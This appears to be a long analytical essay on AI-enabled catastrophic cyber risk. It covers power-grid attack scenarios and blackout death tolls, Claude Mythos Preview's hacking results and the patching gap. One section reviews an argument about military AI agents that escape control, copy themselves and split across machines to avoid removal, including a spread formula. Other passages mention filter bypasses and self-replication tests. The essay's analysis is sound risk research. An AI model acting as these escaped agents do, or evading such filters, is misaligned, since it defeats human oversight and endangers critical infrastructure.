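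An attacker could try to reach this scale either by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting a cascading blackout and then repeatedly preventing recovery. Van der Merwe finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either approach easy. Attackers mostly lack the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. For a worm, one elite exploit may be most of what an attacker needs. Halstead and Righetti chose to study worms before attacks on infrastructure partly for this reason.

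An attack becomes harder to keep secret as the number of targets grows. Suppose that each intrusion independently has a 2% chance of being noticed in time to warn the whole industry. An attacker who breaks into five companies has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of staying hidden. With a hundred companies, the chance falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The 2% figure is invented for illustration, and a warning would not necessarily stop the attack.

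Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason for AI companies to adopt costly safeguards specifically to prevent it. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, and mostly hold back because they fear retaliation. He thinks $10 billion would be a more useful threshold. At $140 per person per day, that corresponds to a week without power for about ten million people, still roughly a thousand times the disruption in Ukraine.

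*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also models attacks well below the $100 billion level. In its scenario for a large American target, a team with a state's resources cuts power to about a million customers. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence without making American retaliation certain. Attackers with limited political aims like these would not want to black out 100 million people even if they could.

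The case against GovAI's relatively reassuring conclusion is that AI may supply the skilled labour that attackers lack. Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, makes this case in a RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). He argues that the shortage of human experts has done more than anything else to keep cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage.

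Sulmeyer and van der Merwe largely agree about what limits attackers, so much depends on how soon AI can do this work reliably. The Chinese espionage campaign that relied on Claude in 2025 had about thirty targets, which is within the range van der Merwe has in mind. But few of those intrusions succeeded, and to attack a grid, hackers who had broken into an office network would still need to understand the equipment at each site and act at the right moment. AI has improved a great deal since then, as Claude Mythos Preview showed in 2026, so the low success rate of 2025 is not very reassuring.

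### Lloyd's of London's scenarios

Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a more expensive scenario in 2015, in which hackers damage generators in the north-eastern United States and cut power to 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reports that the cost would be $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. At the $140 per person per day implied by GovAI's figures, a blackout affecting all 93 million people would cost $243 billion after between eighteen and nineteen days. Lloyd's evidently assumed a longer blackout, higher costs per day, or both.

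Lloyd's called the scenario possible but not necessarily likely, and gave it a "benchmark return period" of 200 years, according to Fortune (2015). Taken literally, this means a yearly chance of 0.5% and an expected loss of about $1.2 billion a year, or $5 billion for the extreme version. But one in 200 is also a standard level of risk that regulators expect insurers to survive, so the figure may reflect insurance rules more than the likelihood of an attack.

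Even the extreme version would cost less than a tenth as much as COVID-19 did. The scenarios include a rise in deaths as health and safety systems fail, but the dollar totals don't measure that rise. Real blackouts provide better evidence of how many people would die.

### How many people die in a blackout

People die in blackouts for many reasons. Home oxygen machines stop, lifts and traffic lights fail, and ambulances arrive late. Some people overheat or freeze, while others are poisoned by fumes from generators run indoors. Doctors rarely mention the power cut on a death certificate, so counts of individual deaths tend to miss many that blackouts cause.

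The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout. Deaths from accidents more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by about a quarter. Anderson and Bell found no sign that the victims would have died within a few days anyway.

Deaths in different blackouts are easier to compare when divided by the number of person-days without power, where one person-day is one person without power for one day.

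| Blackout | People without power | Typical length | Deaths | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | 1 day | 90 (excess deaths) | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | about 20 million | 42 hours | 246 (official count) to 700 (estimated excess) | 7–20 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | more than 50 million | about 10 hours | at least 8 (news reports) | 0.4 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 2,975 (excess deaths) | 11 |

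The Texas blackout happened during a severe winter storm, and most of the victims in the official count died of cold. The higher figure of 700 comes from an analysis by BuzzFeed News. Some of these people would have died in the storm even with the power on. The Iberian figure is probably much too low because it includes only deaths that reporters or officials linked to the blackout at the time. But the weather was mild and most people had power again by the next morning, so the true rate may still have been lower than New York's.

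New York's rate gives a first estimate for the attack in the GovAI study. The city had 8 million people, so 100 million people would suffer 12.5 times as many deaths:

90 × 12.5 = 1,125 deaths a day

1,125 × 7 = about 7,900 deaths in a week

The highest rate for Texas would give a total of about 14,000 deaths. Such an attack would be by far the deadliest cyberattack in history, and more than twice as deadly as the attacks of 11 September 2001. COVID-19 killed nearly 2,800 times as many people as the lower estimate.

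If a blackout left all 340 million Americans without power and the death rate never changed, about 3,800 people would die each day. The toll would reach one million after nearly nine months and would take almost sixteen years to match COVID-19's 22 million.

### When supplies run out

A constant death rate is a reasonable assumption for the first few days, but becomes less reasonable as reserves run down. American hospitals commonly plan for about four days without outside help. Their generators then need more diesel, which is hard to deliver if filling stations and refineries have no power. Water companies need electricity to pump and clean water. Supermarkets restock every few days, and pharmacies soon run short of drugs that need refrigeration.

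The death rate could rise abruptly if dialysis stopped. Roughly 550,000 Americans depend on dialysis, usually three times a week, and many would die within a week or two without it. A typical population of 100 million Americans includes about 160,000 dialysis patients. If every dialysis clinic in the affected area closed for several weeks and nobody could move the patients, deaths among them alone could be more than ten times the 7,900 that the simple calculation gives for the first week.

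Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the death rate starts at New York's level and doubles every week. For 100 million people, the total after n weeks would be

7,900 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This comes to about one million deaths after seven weeks, compared with 55,000 at a constant rate. The estimate therefore depends far more on which rate is assumed than on the exact death toll in New York.

Hurricanes are the best available test of what an attack on the grid could do, because they can cut power to whole regions for weeks. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses them to examine the fear that a cyberattack on the grid would lead to riots and looting, and suspects the fear is greater than the risk. Hurricane Maria, which destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, is the most informative case for deaths. A survey led by Harvard researchers found that the average household had no electricity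 for 84 days of the next three and a half months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February.

The death rate per person-day was almost the same as in New York, even though the blackout lasted about eighty times as long. The match is partly a coincidence, since both estimates are uncertain and the hurricane also wrecked homes and blocked roads. Still, there is no sign that the death rate kept doubling. If a blackout killed the same share of a population of 100 million, about 90,000 people would die.

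However, ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico fuel, food, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and some patients left the island for treatment. About 325 million other Americans still had power, roughly 100 for each of the 3.3 million people who needed help. If half of the United States lost electricity, that ratio would be roughly one to one.

Ukraine lost half of its energy infrastructure without anything like the mass deaths that some Americans predict for a long blackout, which is somewhat reassuring about larger countries. But most Ukrainians have had electricity for at least part of the day, and neighbouring countries have supplied power, equipment and fuel. Neither Ukraine nor Puerto Rico shows what would happen if a very large population lost all its power for months without outside help.

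### Could an attack keep the power off for months?

The most plausible cause of such a long blackout is the loss of many large transformers, which raise voltage so that electricity can travel long distances and lower it again near its destination. Manufacturers build most of them to order. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* reports waits of one to two years for an American-made transformer and nearly three years for an imported one. A single unit can cost more than $10 million, so companies keep few spares. These figures are from 2019 or earlier. More recently, the New York Times' *The Blackout That Could Devastate America* (2026) warned that a blackout could last for years if enough transformers failed.

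The 2019 review also cites a finding that losing nine critical transformers, in certain combinations, could black out the country from coast to coast. The finding concerns how a cascade of failures begins, not how long the blackout would last. Once the cascade was over, engineers could restart most of the grid before replacements arrived by routing power around the missing transformers, perhaps with rationing in some areas. An attacker would have to destroy far more equipment to cause a blackout lasting months.

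Cyberattacks can destroy machines, as Stuxnet did, but that expensive operation worked against only one type of equipment at one site. Transformers have relays and other protections that attackers would have to defeat at each substation. Nobody has publicly shown that a cyberattack could destroy large transformers across a region.

Most of the literature on mass transformer failure is about causes other than attacks, especially solar storms. A repeat of the largest known storm, from 1859, has about a 12% chance of happening in any decade, according to one estimate in the 2019 review. Per year, that is more than twice the probability that Lloyd's gave for its cyberattack. A separate Lloyd's study in 2013 estimated that such a storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for up to one or two years. In response to such fears, the body that sets reliability standards for the American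 grid said that a storm would cause only temporary instability, not large-scale destruction of transformers. Its report was not peer-reviewed, and critics complained that industry insiders had written it in secret. Engineers disagree this much about a natural event with a known physical mechanism, so nobody should be confident about the effects of an attack that has never happened.

### The claim that most Americans would die

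A witness told Congress that a prolonged collapse of the American grid could kill up to 90% of the population. People often attribute this figure to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes high above the Earth. The pulse can damage electronics and power lines across a continent.

*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* found no published model behind the claim and could not confirm any primary source for it. The commission's chairman expressed similar fears in testimony cited by the review, but gave no estimate of deaths.

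The commission did publish an argument, quoted in the advocacy text *Blackout Warfare*, that Americans without electricity would live as people did in earlier centuries. It added that the population was below 60 million for much of the 1800s, and that people then had skills and tools most of their descendants lack. If a country without electricity can support only 60 million people, about 82% of today's 340 million would die.

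The argument has some force, because Americans in 1850 had wells, horses and farms close to their homes, while a modern city depends on food from hundreds of miles away. But the land could have fed more people than lived on it in 1850. The population was growing rapidly then, and it kept growing before most homes had electricity. A modern country without a working grid would still have trucks, diesel engines, stored grain, modern crops and medical knowledge, and other countries could send help. The calculation also assumes that almost nobody restores any power for a year or more, so it is little help in estimating how many people would die in a blackout of one or two months.

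The scenario is also a poor guide to cyberattacks because it begins with a nuclear explosion. In tests for the commission, a simulated pulse made every industrial control system fail. No hacking technique works on all makes of equipment in this way. Even for a nuclear pulse, the published results on transformer damage are incompatible, according to the 2019 review. A 2010 study predicted the collapse of the entire American grid, while a 2017 study by a research body funded by electricity companies predicted damage to only a few scattered transformers.

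The US National Academy of Sciences gave a far lower estimate in a report on terrorism and the grid. According to Security Magazine's *Thousands Could Die in Power Grid Attack* (2012), the academy expected blackouts of weeks or months, costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and, in extreme weather, "hundreds or even thousands of deaths". That is perhaps 100,000 times fewer deaths than if 90% of Americans died. The estimate may be somewhat too low, since a month-long blackout affecting 50 million people would kill about 17,000 at New York's rate. But it is much closer to the death tolls of actual blackouts than the 90% figure, which deserves very little weight.

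### Access that attackers already have

Attackers can collect access to hundreds of sites over several years and then use it all at once. The Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon, which became public in 2023, appears to have had this purpose. According to Georgia Tech, the hackers entered American infrastructure networks and stayed dormant so that China could disrupt communications and power in a future crisis. Russian groups that attacked Ukraine's grid have been scanning industrial devices in the United States, according to a Dragos assessment reported by ASIS International.

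When attackers have gained access in advance, defenders do not see the damage grow from one site to the next and may have no time to respond. This weakens one reason for calling grid attacks bounded, although the attacker still has to do the work for every target. But access can disappear when a company replaces its equipment or finds the intruder, and it does not necessarily give control over the machinery. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* notes that the Chinese intrusions have caused no outages, as one would expect if China is saving them for a war.

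People formerly responsible for these defences are worried, though they disagree about what form an attack would take. For Axios' *The Big One*, seven former officials and security experts described the AI-enabled cyberattack they feared most. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that attackers would cut the power and disable backup systems, preventing a timely recovery. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, considered an attack of unprecedented scale certain, perhaps within one to five years, and named Russia as a possible culprit.

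Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry, because it would make no sense to use the best cyberweapons on everything at once. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone thought fear of a military response would restrain states, but that a state could still cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent inside a water or food system. Deterrence would not prevent an unintended outage, but an accident would be unlikely to keep defeating repair crews at many sites for a week, which van der Merwe thinks the worst attacks require.

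These are informed opinions about what could go wrong, and Panetta identifies the right problem when he discusses backups. But the Axios article gives no death tolls, and only Hayden's prediction has a timescale. "A scale we have not seen before" could also describe a two-day blackout in one American state, which would probably kill dozens or hundreds of people.

### What would have to change

COVID-19 killed twenty-two million people across almost every country. An attack on one country's grid would cause nearly all its deaths in that country, so matching the pandemic's toll in the United States would mean killing about one in every fifteen Americans. The blackout would have to last until shortages of water and food became the main cause of death, over an area too large for neighbouring regions to supply. The attackers would have to destroy equipment faster than engineers could replace it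 or work around it, and emergency supplies would also have to fail.

The most important development that could make this less far-fetched would be AI that can adapt an attack to hundreds of different control systems with little human help, since that would remove the obstacle the GovAI study emphasises most. Utilities could also make an attack easier by standardising on the same remotely controlled equipment and giving up the ability to operate it by hand. Keeping spare transformers and practising manual restarts would make the attackers' task harder, and would also help after a solar storm.

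Most attackers would still have little reason to attack a power grid on this scale. A government that can black out half a continent usually risks losing its own cities in retaliation. It might take that risk in a major war, but it would then probably also fire missiles at the same power stations, and it would be hard to tell how many deaths the hacking caused.

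## Claude Mythos Preview: does patching still limit the damage

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Past computer worms did limited damage partly because one patch could protect every machine that installed it. If AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, patches may offer less protection.

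### What the model could do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

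A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts. That simulation included industrial control systems, and no model had finished it before.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because no staff were watching for intruders, the model started with access to the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say how it would do against good defences. The uncertainty about stronger defences is only partly reassuring, since many hospitals and small utilities are weakly defended.

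Each attack attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used all of them would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500. At a rate of three successes in ten attempts, each success would have cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. A skilled hacker might do twenty hours' work for less, but there are few skilled hackers to hire, and someone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the model at once. Prices have since fallen by about two-thirds, to $8 and $40 for the version in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

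Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that whether they were right depended on the skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range three to thirteen months) on a combination of some fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits for known flaws.

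The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million of free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples, although recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

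The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems in the code, but only one was a security flaw, and its severity was low.

Finding a flaw helps defenders as much as attackers, while a working exploit mainly helps attackers. Defenders do use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, which is probably one reason Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms.

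### From fifty partners to general release

Anthropic first gave the model to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. By June about 150 had received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

The head start was short. On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the public release of Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its filters send dangerous requests to a weaker model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters, to approved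 defenders.

Researchers at Amazon soon got past the filters and had Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government responded with export controls and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, and that a new filter blocked it more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests.

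Access has widened since then. In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more companies' security teams (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*). Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Some of Mythos 5.2's score may reflect memory, since descriptions of the flaws were already public.

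Withholding a model helps only until someone else has one as good. If the trend that Epoch AI measured has continued, the best models from other companies would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest public models. An open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview therefore seems likely in 2027, if not sooner. Once such a model is released, its maker cannot take it back or stop users from removing its safeguards.

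### From a flaw to a protected computer

A patch protects a computer only after someone has found the flaw, written a fix, distributed it and installed it. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the installation of fixes.

| Step | Recent evidence | Change so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026 | Much faster |
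| Write a fix | Developers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them | Faster mainly for companies that fix their own code |
| Distribute it | One Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches | More patches, and some arrive sooner |
| Install it | Organisations took a median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier | Slower in the latest data, which predate Mythos |

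The first two rows come from Anthropic's (2026) public tally of flaws in open-source software, last updated on 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to the developers. Some of the others were duplicates, but many were waiting for a person to check them and write a report. Anthropic had sent developers another 3,225 without an independent check.

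The backlog of possible flaws is growing. In about September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the totals at 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes. By November, Anthropic had added about 11,800 possible flaws and developers had completed 208 more fixes, about one for every 57 flaws added.

Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, doubts that these totals are reliable. The detailed list behind the September tally showed only 202 fixes, not 421. Claude also seemed to exaggerate how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the developers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but it still contains many serious flaws.

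Writing a fix is often easier than getting it adopted. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source developers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they did not have to persuade an outside developer to act.

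Patches quickly reach software that updates itself over the internet. But a published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They then need to write an exploit, the skill at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. Owners who install patches late are therefore in more danger than before, even if the patch came out sooner.

Verizon's annual report on security breaches has the best data on patch installation. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Information Security Buzz (2026). The number of listed flaws that organisations had to deal with rose by half. Attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of breaches, more often than through stolen passwords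 for the first time.

Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Their data covered November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so organisations were already falling behind on patching before Mythos Preview existed.

If a fix takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, a typical computer stays exposed for 57 days after someone reports the flaw. An AI that wrote every fix instantly would cut that time by only about a quarter. To cut it much further, organisations would have to let software update itself, or at least get much faster at testing and installing patches.

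Attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list of known exploited flaws fell from 120 to 80 days. Of the listed flaws, 23%, a slightly smaller share than before, showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. A patch cannot prevent those first attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells government bodies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, fourteen times faster than Verizon's median.

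### Machines that nobody updates

Some equipment never gets the patch. Hospitals often have to wait for the manufacturer to test and approve an update for a scanner or drug pump, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the device. Power and water companies have much the same problem with their control software.

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to create a fake bank website that looked genuine. Its developers have fixed wolfSSL, but each device maker must still add the new version to its products and get it to customers. Anthropic warns that its count of fixes does not show how many people have installed them. Its public list also includes flaws in open62541, which lets industrial machines exchange data, and in DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health records.

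If owners never update a kind of device and replace it every fifteen years, half the vulnerable devices will still be in use after seven and a half years. Finding a flaw in such a device helps attackers more than defenders, because only attackers can act on it quickly. Owners can still disconnect the device from the internet or put it on a separate network, but only if they know it is there.

AISI's second simulation suggests that AI could attack industrial systems. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the simulation's office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack machinery. The newer version finished the whole simulation a month later. Completing one simulated plant is still far from disabling hundreds of real ones with different equipment, which a catastrophic attack would require according to the GovAI study of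 the power grid.

### Removing flaws before attackers find them

In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers because defenders can search their code for flaws before they release it. If developers remove a flaw at that stage, customers never have to install a patch for it.

Firefox is the best example so far. Its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec said that each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that they were not close to running out, because Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of the version before it. New features can also add flaws.

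Defenders also need access to the best model. A security company told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other leading model it tested. While only defenders have Mythos 5.2, they can fix flaws that attackers would miss. If attackers got an equally good model first, they would have the same advantage over anyone using weaker ones.

Formal proofs could do more than searching for bugs. A proof can show that a program will never fail in a particular way on any input the proof covers, while a test shows only that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. A computer can check every step of the proof. Proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. If AI can write proofs, it could make them practical for far more programs.

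A proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size does not rule out such an error on longer inputs.

Memory errors account for most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list, so even a proof this narrow could prevent many attacks. But the serious flaw in wolfSSL was a mistake in how the program checked certificates, and a proof about memory would not have caught it. No proof about code would have stopped the attackers who entered Change Healthcare with a stolen password. The owners of old equipment, who rarely install updates, would also have to install the proven version before it protected them.

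### What attackers gain in the meantime

An attacker can choose the easiest target. If 90% of America's 6,000 hospitals patched a flaw in time, 600 would still be vulnerable. Before AI, a criminal might not have had the skill or patience to write an exploit for a flaw that affected so few organisations, but a model that can write one with little effort makes such flaws worth using.

Anthropic acknowledges that the transition is dangerous, because models like Mythos find flaws quickly while people still patch them slowly. Its list of confirmed but unreported flaws is also an attractive target. Anthropic presumably guards the list carefully, but the NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit despite guarding it carefully too, and two worms used it within months.

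VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, of which attackers had so far used 14, or 1.3%. Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) that, for now, leading AI models were more likely to help defenders strengthen their software than to help attackers find flaws first.

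That conclusion may be right, but the 1.3% figure is weak support for it. Newly exploited flaws of all kinds equaled 1.4% of the number published, so flaws found with AI seem about as likely to be exploited as any others. The count also leaves out attackers who used AI to find a flaw and kept quiet about it. It ends in June 2026, only a few weeks after the first public release of a model in this class.

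Attacks were already increasing before Mythos could have been the cause. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

For phones, browsers and other software that updates itself, patching should keep working well and may improve. Organisations that take weeks to install a patch are already in more danger than before, and old industrial and medical equipment is at even greater risk. More successful break-ins would mostly mean more theft and ransomware, which is bounded harm even when the total is very large. The danger would be different in kind if AI let an attack keep spreading and change its methods whenever defenders blocked one.

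### AI agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this could happen without superintelligent AI. They describe a military AI system that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself and that its makers can no longer control. Their argument has three main premises.

The first premise is that such a system is nearly possible. Dubber and Lazar use the arms company Lockheed Martin's seven stages of a cyberattack, from studying the target to doing the intended damage, and cite AI tools that can already do much of the work at every stage but the last. The hardest part left is a reliable planner to direct the other tools. In 2025 they called this a technical possibility, not a fact. In AISI's tests the following year, one model carried out a 32-step attack from start to finish, which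 makes the premise considerably stronger.

The second premise is that governments have reasons to build these agents and to aim them at electricity, water and fuel. Threatening to disrupt daily life gives a government leverage over its enemies. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the internet. Governments that fear falling behind may deploy such agents before testing them properly.

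Finally, Dubber and Lazar argue that an escaped agent could be almost impossible to remove. An autonomous tank runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself to computers around the world. It could also split itself across many machines and store spare pieces on others. If defenders shut down some of the machines, the rest could replace them, so nobody could be sure the agent was gone.

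This agent would replicate itself as a worm does. But if it rewrote its own code and looked for new flaws, its copies would share no single weakness like WannaCry's kill switch, and patching one flaw would not protect a machine that had another.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in controlled conditions. In RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI researchers published in 2025, models could rent computers online, write programs that spread by themselves and copy an AI model's files out of a poorly secured system. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep themselves running for long, and the researchers did not consider them a credible threat at the time. In 2026 other researchers built the AI-driven worm that learned as it spread, though only in an isolated laboratory. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's networks also matters because an agent must take over a computer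 before it can run a copy of itself there.

### Limits on computing power and secrecy

A worm can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, but a capable AI model needs expensive chips and a lot of memory. The reproduction number for a self-copying agent is roughly

R = machines it breaks into per day × share that can run a full copy × days until someone removes the copy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy breaks into 50 machines a day, that one machine in a thousand is powerful enough to run another copy, and that a copy lasts ten days. R is then 0.5, and the agent dies out. If one machine in 200 is powerful enough, R is 2.5 and the agent spreads. Whether the harm is bounded or self-replicating could therefore depend on how powerful ordinary computers are and how small a capable model can be. Ordinary computers are becoming more powerful and capable models are becoming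 smaller, and both trends make it easier for the agent to spread.

An AI agent that has to copy a large model would also spread more slowly than the worst worms, at least outside data centres, and people would have more time to react. The SQL Slammer worm infected most of its targets in ten minutes because it was tiny. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, though inside a fast data centre it might take less than fifteen minutes.

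Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model between distant machines makes it slow and easier to notice, but they think this is an engineering problem that a well-funded government could solve within a few years. On detection, they cite several cases in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks before anyone noticed. An agent could also put full copies only on powerful, neglected machines and leave small programs on the rest.

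These cases do not quite answer the objection. A thief needs to go unnoticed in one network for a while, whereas the agent would have to keep avoiding detection on every machine that held a full copy. Those machines would mostly be in data centres, whose owners can see an unexplained rise in the use of expensive chips. Shutting down the full copies would make the small programs much less dangerous if they depended on those copies for instructions. The agent could instead use stolen accounts to query a commercial AI model, but the company running the model could cut it off.

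Dubber and Lazar also discuss whether such an agent would be too unreliable to work. They point out that WannaCry and NotPetya did, by their figures, more than $14 billion of damage although neither could adapt, and that computer networks are easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield. This reply is good for office networks but less convincing for power stations, where the agent would need to understand machinery that differs from site to site and would have few chances to learn from mistakes without being noticed.

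The largest gap in the argument is the step from an agent persisting to people dying. The paper gives no probability and no estimate of how many people would die. Its smallest example of a catastrophe is about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed some 230,000 people. At the death rate of New York's 2003 blackout, 100 million people would have to lose power for nearly seven months for that many to die. An agent that survives on the internet for years could attack again each time engineers restored the power, which makes such a long blackout more plausible than with human hackers. But engineers could disconnect the controls and run the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

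Dubber and Lazar recommend much the same precautions, including manual controls, separate networks and paper copies of essential records. These would also help against ordinary attacks, so there is a good case for them even if an agent is very unlikely to escape. They doubt that an international ban would work, because governments could not check whether others were complying and stolen code spreads easily. They still want governments to keep such agents away from proxies and to avoid leaks.

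### How hacking could lead to nuclear or biological attacks

Cyberattacks could also kill a great many people by making other weapons more likely to be used. A country that suddenly lost its military communications might believe a nuclear attack was coming. If an autonomous agent had carried out the cyberattack, even the government that built the agent might be unable to call it off or prove that the cyberattack was unintended.

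Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have said they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. That rules out the most direct route, in which a machine starts a nuclear war, but people can still make the wrong decision because of false or missing information.

If cyberattacks raised the yearly probability of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people by just one in 100,000, they would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, far more than ransomware appears to cause among Medicare patients. Nobody knows whether the true increase is larger or smaller. A government deciding how much to spend on cybersecurity should count avoiding these deaths as a benefit, even if they are also counted in the toll of nuclear weapons.

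Hackers could also steal knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon. Unpublished research is one target, but a capable AI model may be more valuable because it could answer questions and help correct mistakes. Anthropic's biology filters work only while the model runs on computers the company controls, so a thief with the model's files could run it without the filters. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a law requiring companies to protect these files.

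A stolen model is hard to contain even if it cannot spread by itself as a worm does. The owner can repair the flaw that let the thief in but cannot recover the information, and each thief or buyer can make more copies. To carry out a biological attack, the thief would still need materials, laboratory skill and the wish to kill, so theft makes such an attack more likely but not easy.

### Why the cyber risk arrived first

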